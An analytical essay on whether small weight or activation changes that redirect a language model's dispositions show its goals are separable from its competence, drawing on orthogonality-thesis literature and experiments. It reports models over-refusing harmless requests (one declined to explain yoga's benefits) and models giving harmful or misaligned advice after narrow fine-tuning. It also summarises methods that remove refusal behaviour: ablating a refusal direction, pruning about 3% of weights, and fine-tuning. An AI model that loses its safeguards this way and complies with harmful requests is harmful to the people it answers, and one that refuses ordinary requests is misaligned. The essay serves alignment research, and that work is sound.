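# Do small changes that unlock abilities undercut the case that an AI model's goals are separate from its competence?

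## What could the size of a change tell us about a model's goals?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, and billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine which piece comes next. A tiny adjustment to those numbers can change what a model is disposed to do, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests, while leaving its scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics roughly the same. The small size of the adjustment does not by itself show that a model's goals are separate from its abilities, because equally tiny adjustments can also raise its mathematics scores, and skill at mathematics is an ability.

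An aim here is whatever a model is disposed to bring about. Aims range from modest habits, such as refusing certain requests, to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake across many situations. Competence is what a model can do when something gets it to do so, which may be more than it does by default.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the view that goals and abilities can vary independently in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with each point standing for a possible agent. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so the thesis allows for a brilliant planner whose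 only goal is to count the grains of sand on one island.

Bostrom added the caveat that, for an agent to have a set of motivations at all, those motivations may need to be functionally integrated with its decision processes. His thesis therefore allows goals and abilities to be thoroughly mixed together inside any one agent. It requires only that equally able agents could have different goals. In a footnote, he added that he was claiming logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

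Later versions keep that restriction. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a strong form, which holds that an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond computing how to reach that goal. *Orthogonality*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for the thesis by example. Some mind could work out how to make tiny titanium cubes if paid enough, and the same calculations could directly drive another mind's actions. The supplement then grants that this shows nothing about how easy it is to create an AI with one objective or another.

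No particular language model could refute a claim that something is merely possible. People cite trained models because they have a more practical question in mind. *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, a forum post, asks whether anyone could realistically build a general intelligence with a given specific goal. It answers that the evidence so far points to "no", because chess engines and protein-folding models had narrow goals and developed narrow abilities. That evidence concerns systems trained from scratch on a narrow objective. It doesn't show what happens when someone redirects a model that is already generally competent.

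Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models. He argues that they learn from human writing, which carries its authors' values along with their knowledge, so a model selects continuations that are both factually correct and morally acceptable. He says this is also why a model asked to maximise paperclip production will never propose human flesh as raw material. His premise about learning is plausible, but his conclusion is too strong. Values and knowledge that a model learns together can still vary separately afterwards, and researchers have made models recommend crimes by fine-tuning them on a few thousand examples of insecure code. *Evidence of value convergence without RLHF*, another forum post, has a similar gap. Its author gave a model trained only to predict text a fictional scenario about using a sentient alien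 species as unpaid labour, and in 82% of 50 trials the model recommended against it. The author considers this a direct challenge to the thesis. The result shows which attitude one model tends to pick up from human text, but it is little evidence about which other attitudes the same competence could serve.

On the opposite side, *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that ChatGPT can explain why feeding a vulnerable person's delusions is wrong, yet in long conversations it flatters such people and escalates. So a model can describe a norm and fail to follow it. This too is an observation of an unaltered model, with nothing held fixed. A sharper test makes a small change to one model and compares it before and after.

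### How developers change a trained model

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why such a simple task produces abilities. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some grasp of multiplication, and to continue a story about two rivals, it needs some idea of what each of them wants. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. All later training is post-training, and most of it is fine-tuning, which further adjusts weights that have already been trained.

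In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example prompts with good responses, and training nudges the model's weights to make each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of those responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check of correctness, such as comparing a final number with the known answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

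Fine-tuning need not touch all the weights. An adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small trainable correction. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + AB,

where A is tall and narrow and B is short and wide. A matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers; the thinnest possible A and B together hold 8,192. Adapters often amount to 1–2% of the whole model, according to Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, and can be far smaller: they cite one for GPT-3 with 37.7 million trained numbers against the model's 175 billion.

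A steering vector is a fixed direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, to make some behaviour more or less likely. The model's weights don't change. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered 11 models with directions for moral concerns. Within the range of steering strengths used in its main experiments, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Over a wider range, one base model lost up to 5.20 points.

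Developers use much the same methods to shape a model's character and its skills. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* (2026) describes "character training" as post-training that puts traits, values and manner into the weights. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the International AI Safety Report's finding that improvements in capability, too, increasingly come from post-training. Any inference from the size of a fine-tuning change has to account for this overlap.

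### Four ways to measure a small change

The footprint of a change is its size, and researchers count it in at least four units.

Parameters are the numbers that training was free to adjust. Examples are the distinct items in the training data. Bits measure how much information it takes to specify the change. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses this idea to define the complexity of a task, given a pre-trained model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score using that model. Altered tokens measure the change in the output. One runs the changed model and checks at each position whether the original model, given the same text so far, would have chosen the same token. The number of positions where the two differ is the footprint.

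The four measures can give very different results. Suppose a developer fine-tunes all seven billion weights of a model on 20 conversations, and the only effect is that replies which used to open with "Sure" now open with "Certainly". This change is as large as possible when measured by parameters, but tiny when measured by examples. It is even smaller in bits, since a one-line find-and-replace program would do the same job, and it alters only one token per reply.

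A small change to a model can come from a large amount of training data. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an adapter of only 13 numbers for a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. At 16 bits per number, the adapter held 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The training set held 7,500 problems. With four attempts per problem and three passes through the data, the right-or-wrong rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, far more than the adapter could store. The count of 13 also understates how much of the model changes. The method multiplies the trained numbers by fixed random matrices and by components of the model's own weights, which shifts whole weight matrices throughout the network.

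Whatever the unit, the footprint also depends on the starting model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found that getting strong performance from a model that has only been pre-trained often takes a program of megabytes to gigabytes, but less than a kilobyte after post-training. A small footprint in any unit also doesn't guarantee a small effect. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, starts from the repeated finding that fine-tuning on a few examples causes unplanned changes in unrelated behaviour.

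### From a small change to separable goals

The argument that small changes reveal separate goals tends to appear in fragments. Reconstructed in full, it runs:

1. A change with a small footprint redirects a model's aims.
2. The model's general competence survives that change.
3. A change with so small a footprint could redirect aims and spare competence only if aims were something distinct from competence.
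4. Therefore the model's aims are separable from its general competence.

"Separable" can mean two things in the conclusion. The weaker claim, goal separability, is that a model's aims can change while its general competence stays the same. The stronger location claim is that aims occupy a different part of the model from competence. A textbook planning program would satisfy both, because one component predicts consequences and another ranks them, so a programmer can replace the ranking without changing the predictor. A language model has no component labelled for ranking, but it could still satisfy goal separability if, after a slight shift in its weights, it pursued different aims equally well.

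Goal separability hardly needs the argument's third premise. If a change altered the model's aim but not its competence, then the aim can vary while competence stays fixed, at least for that aim and that measure of competence. This would be true even if the change had affected every weight in the model. The small size of the change matters mainly as support for the location claim.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which offers a theory of why fine-tuning erodes safety training, infers from the small size of a change that alignment has a location in the model. Its introduction states that alignment "appears to reside in a small subspace of the parameter space", citing a finding that pruning 3% of specific weights makes safety behaviour collapse, while pruning similar proportions elsewhere leaves capabilities intact. As described there, the comparison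 does not include how the model's capabilities fared when the safety-critical 3% was removed. The paper's formal definition also treats alignment as a set of skills, each measured by how probable the model makes a reference set of responses, so it would apply equally well to skill at algebra.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the idea that good behaviour is a detachable layer on a neutral core, arguing that fine-tuning updates the same parameters that encode knowledge and skills. This is a good reason not to assume the location claim, but it doesn't refute it, because an update that may change every weight can still produce its effect through only a few of them.

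### The symmetry objection

The experiment with 13 parameters is awkward for anyone who relies on smallness. The objection it suggests, again as a reconstruction, goes like this:

1. Changes with equally small footprints raise a model's scores on reasoning tasks.
2. They do not show that reasoning is distinct from general competence, since reasoning is part of general competence.
3. A likelier explanation is elicitation: the model could already produce the reasoning, and the change brought it out.
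4. The same explanation is available when a small change redirects an aim.
5. So a small footprint does not show that aims are distinct from competence.

The objection targets premise 3 of the argument for separability, which infers that aims must be distinct from competence because such a small change redirected them. It does not dispute that small changes redirect aims, and it leaves open the possibility that aims and competence are entirely distinct, even stored in different weights. Similarly, a short typed command can open a chess program or a word processor, but the command's length doesn't show whether the two programs share code.

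A defender can give up premise 3, settle for goal separability, and rest the case on the first two premises. The case then depends on whether competence survives the change. The reasoning result undercuts the natural assumption that such a small change could hardly have damaged anything. If changing 13 numbers can raise a mathematics score by 15 points, a small change can also lower one.

So competence has to be measured, and the results are mixed. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) fine-tuned models to give less weight to particular values. Across the ten resulting versions of Qwen3 8B, average scores fell only slightly, from 72.98 to 71.56 on MMLU and from 88.55 to 87.22 on GSM8K. The losses were larger in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which trained adapters on records of human behaviour. GSM8K accuracy fell significantly in six of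 eight models, by 25 points in the smallest and 12 in one with 14 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns of the converse error, in which an experimenter sees bad answers from a model damaged by fine-tuning and mistakes them for a new disposition. Its definition of broad misalignment therefore excludes anything that a loss of capability explains.

A lower score need not mean that a model has lost competence. In controlled tasks, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It typically added a thin "wrapper" that made them seem to have changed, and a few steps of further training revived them. This supports the defender, because competence may survive even when a test suggests it did not, but it also supports the objector, because small changes hid and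 restored an ability.

Elicitation also limits how much of Bostrom's thesis these experiments could support, even when competence holds steady. Marks and colleagues hold that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training "elicits and refines" one of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a direction present before fine-tuning carries the misaligned behaviour. If small changes work by selecting among dispositions learned from human text, they show that the same competence can serve any of those dispositions. A final goal that no human author ever wrote down would be much harder to install, and the small size of the changes that affect refusal or malice gives little idea of how large a change it would take.

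## How small a change redirects what a model is disposed to do?

Refusal is the disposition researchers have studied most closely. Developers fine-tune chat models to decline dangerous requests, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the source of these refusals in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, which gave them a single direction in a space of thousands of dimensions.

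Unaltered, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers instead. When the researchers added it, the models refused harmless requests as well. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous. The effect varied between model families. On a second set of harmful requests, three altered Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%. An altered Llama-2 model with 70 billion parameters complied with 4% with its standard opening instructions and 63% without them, so the text before a request still strongly influenced whether the model refused.

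The argument for goal separability depends on what happened to everything else. Arditi and colleagues ran the models on four standard tests before and after the change. MMLU and GSM8K are the broad exam and the mathematics problems described earlier, ARC consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. These are the scores, before and after, for the largest model in each family:

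| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

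On the first three tests, the largest loss was 1.4 points, and several scores rose. Of all 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B changed on such tests by more than chance would explain. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell in every model shown. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation come close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. If so, the drop may reflect a change in disposition rather than a loss of competence, though the score alone isn't enough to tell which, because a model that repeats a myth by default may still be able to state the fact.

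Removing a refusal direction may do more harm to harder reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models that reason at length before answering, and found that removing this direction generally lowered their scores on difficult mathematics and science problems.

The same direction also controls refusal in languages other than English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted it from English prompts and removed it while models answered harmful requests in 14 languages. Compliance rose substantially in all of them. Directions extracted from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well.

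This direction does not control every kind of refusal. Models also decline requests that are incomplete or that ask for something they cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, extracted a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles, and typically found values of 0.4 to 0.6. After the researchers removed the safety direction, models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often a model refused, but the way it refused mainly depended on which direction they added. One direction is therefore enough to make a model refuse more or less often, though the model's own mechanism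 for producing refusals has more parts.

### A few per cent of the weights

Removing a direction from the activations doesn't show which weights produce the behaviour. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for those weights in two Llama-2 chat models in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored each weight's importance to refusing harmful requests and to following ordinary instructions, then isolated the weights that mattered for refusal but much less for following instructions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing under 3% of the weights raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six tests of language understanding and reasoning stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model.

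That loss could be larger than it looks. Three of the six tests offer two choices and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. The intact model scored about 0.2 above that, and a drop to 0.5 would erase nearly two-fifths of the margin. A second method preserved more accuracy. It splits each weight matrix into 4,096 simple components, called ranks, of the same form as the thinnest adapter. Removing fewer than 100 of these, about 2.5%, kept accuracy at 0.58, but the model complied with 71% of harmful requests in ordinary use and over 90% under two kinds of attack.

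Competence survived partly because the researchers chose weights whose removal would spare it. When they removed the weights most important for safety without first excluding those also needed for ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important rank reduced it to 0.38. Much of what a model uses to refuse requests is evidently also needed to answer them. Wei and colleagues explain that a model has to understand a request, such as one for steps to commit fraud, before it can decline it.

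Removing a small set of weights changes refusal and largely spares competence, as goal separability requires. The evidence gives less support to the claim that refusal is located in those weights, because they are what remains after subtracting a large overlap with the weights that matter for competence. Changing other weights can have the same effect. Wei and colleagues froze 48% of the model's weights, prioritizing those that mattered most for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on 50 harmless examples. The model still complied with 91% of harmful requests, the same as with nothing frozen.

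### From refusing less to giving harmful advice

A model that stops refusing does what its user asks. More surprisingly, a small change can also make a model give harmful answers to people who asked for help. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, leads it to misbehave on unrelated questions.

In 2025 Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied this effect in Qwen2.5-14B. After the model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 18.8% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. The researchers calculated the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then added this direction to the activations of the original chat model, which had not been trained on the bad advice. At the most effective settings, up to 50% of the original model's answers became misaligned.

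The direction also carried over between fine-tuned models. The researchers extracted one from a medical model whose only changes were nine adapters of the smallest kind. They then removed it from a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, which had 336 larger adapters. The sports model's misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. An answer counted as misaligned only if a judging model also rated it coherent, which excludes gibberish but doesn't test competence.

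Another of their models complicates the idea of a single misalignment direction. Its only modification was one thin adapter, which in effect adds one fixed direction to the activations in varying amounts, and this was enough to make it misaligned. Yet the adapter's direction was almost at right angles to the direction the researchers had extracted at the same layer, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04.

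The researchers found some evidence for two explanations. First, the adapter's direction contained a little of the other direction, and deleting that component reduced misalignment by 30%. Second, the two directions had converging effects later in the network, where the changes they caused had a cosine similarity of 0.42. An experimenter who had found only one direction might well have concluded that misalignment was located there.

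How far such a direction transfers seems to depend on the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports similarities averaging 0.77 between directions from models trained on medical and on financial advice, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%. When the researchers instead removed the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code, the medical model's misalignment rose to 15.28%. Rewriting advice as code, and code as advice, also changed how much misalignment the training caused, even though the content stayed the same. The transfer from medical to sports advice may therefore depend a good deal on the form the two datasets share.

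Models that share a direction might also share the components that act on it. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this on three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, and ranked 368 of them in each version by how far each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three versions. They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with what the original model would have produced there:

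| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, so the contrast is good evidence that the selected heads matter. But the evidence comes from only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, and from versions of a single model. The same heads could recur because those versions share a common ancestor. A head can also pass on a change that fine-tuning made earlier in the network. On 30 mathematics questions, restoring the heads changed the score by at most one, but a test that short could easily miss a modest loss.

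The broadest evidence on competence comes from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured capability separately from misalignment, using science questions, mathematics problems and instruction-following. Averaged over the datasets, six of the models stayed within 1.7 points of their original scores, while Ministral-3 14B lost 6.7 points and Gemma 3 4B lost 5.9. Ministral also became the most misaligned, so some of its apparent misalignment may be damage to its capabilities.

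Gemma 3 12B better supports the view that goals are separate from competence. Its capability score rose by 1.3 points, while its misbehaviour rate rose, on average, by 22% of the gap between its starting rate and the worst possible rate. But the share of its answers that were coherent fell by 14 points. Coherence fell in all eight models, and a model that rambles more often has lost some competence, even if its exam scores don't fall. The same training hardly affected Qwen3.8 27B, whose rate of misaligned answers went from 13.5% to 13.7%, possibly because the adapter could not reach much of that model's unusual architecture.

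### What did these changes redirect?

A model that no longer refuses a harmful request may no longer recognize the harm, or may recognize it and answer anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for the second possibility in three chat models. At the end of the user's request, the models' activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful. Just before the reply began, they clustered mainly by whether the model would refuse. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the internal signal of harmfulness.

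One of their supporting tests is harder to interpret. They gave a model a harmless request about killing the lights in a room and asked whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to produce "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction produced "No". The two directions therefore have different effects, but the "No" could mean either that the model judged the request safe or that it was refusing to answer. The fine-tuning results are more persuasive. They suggest that fine-tuning can weaken the link between recognising harm and declining to help, while leaving the recognition largely intact. Of all these findings, this comes closest to a change in a model's aim with its knowledge held fixed.

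Such a change alters how a model responds to a certain kind of request, but saying that an agent has a goal claims more. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a mouse in a maze that keeps heading for some cheese. The mouse may want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and its path through one maze fits all three. To tell which, an observer would have to vary the situation, for instance by swapping the cheese or moving it to another maze. Rajcic and Søgaard also distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it, since a stone that craved cheese would behave like any other stone. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if they are wrong about that, scoring replies to a set of questions is like watching the mouse in one maze. The experiments on refusal and bad advice never put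 an obstacle between the model and a supposed goal to see whether it would find another way.

When researchers varied the questions widely, the models did not seem to be pursuing a general goal. Li and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on 822 prompts and measured how far each prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations. Answers to more distant prompts tended to be less harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model with a settled goal of harming people should give harmful answers on any topic. When the researchers instead instructed unmodified models to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero, although individual models varied a great deal. The measure of harmfulness is imperfect, since the judging model's scores correlated with a human's at only 0.60. Even so, the pattern fits a bad habit that spreads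 to similar questions better than it fits a new final goal.

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) list four possible sources of behaviour that seems to come from a hidden goal: following ambiguous instructions, playing a role, relying on a rule of thumb that training rewarded, and having a genuine internal goal. They also show that the same set of answers can yield misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judging model and the treatment of borderline scores. Fine-tuning a model only on unpopular aesthetic tastes produced a rate of 5.88%. The larger effects, such as the 50% from steering Qwen2.5-14B, are well beyond that kind of noise and establish that a small change can redirect a disposition. But none of these experiments shows a model acquiring a new final goal and pursuing it across situations.

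## How small a change improves a model's reasoning?

The symmetry objection depends on how small a change can improve a model's reasoning. Researchers have made the change smaller in two ways, by adjusting fewer parameters and by training on fewer problems.

### From millions of trained numbers to 13

Morris and colleagues raised a Qwen2.5 model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91% with an adapter of just 13 trained numbers. To make one that small, they had to invent a new kind of adapter, which they call TinyLoRA. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter needs as many trained numbers for each weight matrix as the matrix has rows and columns combined. For a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, that comes to about three million numbers.

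An earlier method, LoRA-XS, gets below that floor by borrowing the bulky parts of the adapter from the model itself. It relies on singular value decomposition, a standard technique that rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple components. Each component picks up one pattern in the input and turns it into one pattern in the output, with a certain strength. LoRA-XS takes the r strongest components of a weight matrix W and freezes them, with the output patterns in U, the strengths in Σ and the input patterns in V. Training adjusts only a small square matrix R that sits between them:

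W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ.

R has r rows and r columns, and its entries determine how much of each input pattern goes to each output pattern. If r is 1, R is a single number.

One number per matrix still adds up. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers, each with seven matrices that an adapter would usually modify, so LoRA-XS needs at least 560 numbers. TinyLoRA goes lower by no longer training the entries of R separately. It builds R out of fixed random matrices P₁, P₂ and so on:

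W′ = W + UΣ(∑ᵢ vᵢPᵢ)Vᵀ,

where the large ∑ is an ordinary sum. The computer draws the random matrices once and never changes them. Training adjusts only the short list of numbers v, and many weight matrices can share the same list.

In the simplest case, v holds one number and r is 2, the value that Morris and colleagues used in their main experiments. P₁ is then a square of four fixed random numbers that determine how the matrix's two strongest components are mixed. Training adjusts only the number in v, which sets how much of that mixture to add or subtract. The Qwen2.5 model has 28 layers and 196 such matrices, so each of the 13 numbers controls about 15 of them.

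The adapter's 26 bytes are just enough for a computer to store the alphabet. The facts and methods needed to solve school word problems would not fit in that space, so the frozen weights must supply nearly all of them. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the knowledge may already be in the model, and that training may change only the style of the answers, perhaps by making them longer.

The training signal is sparse too. Morris and colleagues used a form of RLVR called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same problem. Each answer i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, from which the algorithm computes an advantage:

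Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is three times as large as each failure's negative advantage. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. The model writes all of these answers itself. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses ready-made solutions instead, reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers.

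### How much did 13 numbers improve?

Training a single number raised accuracy on GSM8K by about 4 points. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%, which Morris and colleagues count as 95% of the gain from training every weight. By that measure, training 13 numbers gives about three-quarters of the gain.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting score. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and listed the untrained model's GSM8K score as 88.2%, instead of 76% in the first experiment. Training 13 numbers raised the score to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points rather than 15, although the final scores in the two experiments were nearly the same. An untrained model's score can vary a lot with the wording of the prompt and the answer format the checker expects, so part of the 15-point gain may come from the model learning to format answers it could already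 find.

The second experiment also covered five harder tests, which leave more room for improvement. Over all six tests, the untrained model averaged 40.3% and the fully trained one 55.2%, a gain of 14.9 points. Training only 13 numbers raised the average to 50.1%, a gain of 9.8 points. The gap recovered, which is the share of full training's gain that a smaller change reproduces, was therefore 66%.

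| Trained numbers | Average over six tests | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 49 | 49.6% | 62% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 95% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 96% |
| 7.6 billion (all weights) | 55.2% | 100% |

Results varied widely around this average, evidently depending on the kind of problem. With 13 numbers, the model recovered about three-quarters of the gap on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on two American school competitions. On Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate science problems from MIT courses, it recovered only 11% with 13 numbers but 88% with 196.

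For these percentages, Morris and colleagues took the bottom and top of the gap from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reports scores for the base model Qwen2.5-7B before and after full training on about 8,000 problems. Morris and colleagues label their model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat version that its developer had already fine-tuned. If that label is right, the percentages are also flawed, because the calculation subtracts the base model's starting score from the chat model's result.

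The developer's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chat version 75.5% on MATH, the larger test from which the MATH500 problems come. The adapter with 13 numbers scored 74.6% on MATH500. The questions and prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but an adapter that started from the chat version may have added little or nothing on that test. If the label is wrong and the adapters started from the base model, the percentages are still valid. Comparisons between adapters are safer in either case. Going from 13 numbers to 196 added 3.1 points to the average, and multiplying that count by 512 added only 1.4 more.

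### Larger models need smaller changes

Morris and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment on Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers, in absolute terms, to reach 95% of the score from full training. The smallest adapters hardly helped the smallest models. Extrapolating from this trend, the researchers suggest that a model with trillions of parameters might need only a handful of trained numbers for many tasks.

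How much a small change helps also depends on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well. With 100 trained numbers, a Llama model with three billion parameters reached 60% on GSM8K, while a Qwen model of similar size averaged 74%. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. Results also varied within the Qwen family, where training 196 numbers closed 87% of the gap for the general 7-billion-parameter model but 29% for a version specialised in mathematics.

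This pattern makes it hard to treat the size of a change as a measure of how separate an ability is. If a small change showed that reasoning was distinct from the rest of a model's competence, reasoning would have to become more distinct as models grow, and be more distinct in Qwen than in Llama. A simpler explanation is that larger and better-prepared models can already do more, so a smaller change is enough to bring out their reasoning. Similarly, if a small change easily flips a large model's refusals, that may be because the model has thoroughly learned both to refuse and to comply.

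### From a thousand training problems to one

Supervised fine-tuning might need little data to improve a model's reasoning. In early 2025, LIMO and s1 each trained a model on roughly a thousand carefully chosen problems with full worked solutions, and each reported strong results on competition mathematics. LIMO argued that pre-training had already supplied the knowledge and that the examples mainly showed the model how to use it. However, a thousand long solutions still contain far more information than a thousand right-or-wrong verdicts.

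Later that year, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) reduced the training set to a single problem. The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters that specialises in mathematics. Each training batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and RLVR was applied as usual. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including the chosen one, gave 73.6% on MATH500 and an average of 35.9%. With 7,500 problems, the average was 36.7%.

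A geometry problem produced that result. Another problem, which the researchers examined more closely, did nearly as well, and it shows how little the model had to learn. The pressure P of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area A and the cube of the wind's speed V, so P = kAV³, where k is a constant. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The task is to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The first case gives k = 1/256, and the second then gives V³ = 2,048, so V is about 12.7 miles per hour.

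The untrained model usually reached the cube root, and 58% of its 128 attempts gave 12.7 as the answer. The answer key listed 12.8, which is slightly wrong, and only 6% of attempts matched it. Training on this problem nevertheless raised the model's MATH500 score to 72.8%. Correcting the key to 12.7 produced about the same improvement.

Accuracy also improved on types of problems that were not in training. Training on the geometry problem raised accuracy on MATH500's geometry questions from 39.0% to 63.4%, but accuracy rose even more in algebra, from 37.1% to 89.5%, and in number theory, from 24.2% to 83.9%. Outside mathematics, accuracy on the easier ARC science questions rose from 48.0% to 55.8%, whereas training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. Accuracy on the harder ARC questions rose less, from 30.2% to 33.4%.

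Much of the improvement was in the format of the answers. Before training, only 60% of the model's responses to MATH500 contained the box in which the checker looks for a final answer, and many trailed off into repetition. The researchers tried rewarding the model for any answer that the checker could read, right or wrong. Training on only the wind problem with this reward raised the MATH500 score by 29 points to 65.4%, compared with a gain of 37 points from rewarding answers that matched the key. Averaged over six tests, the format reward produced two-thirds of the gain. The remaining third needs another explanation, such as more careful working.

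Wang and colleagues also tried improving models' answers without changing any weights. They put the wind problem in the prompt, along with a solution the model had written, and then asked the test questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, went from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH500, most of the way to the 79.2% it reached after training on the same problem. Four standard examples from Qwen's evaluation software brought it to only 59.2%, so the choice of example made a big difference.

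The next table shows what training on the wind problem did for five starting models, with MATH500 scores throughout:

| Starting model | Untrained | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
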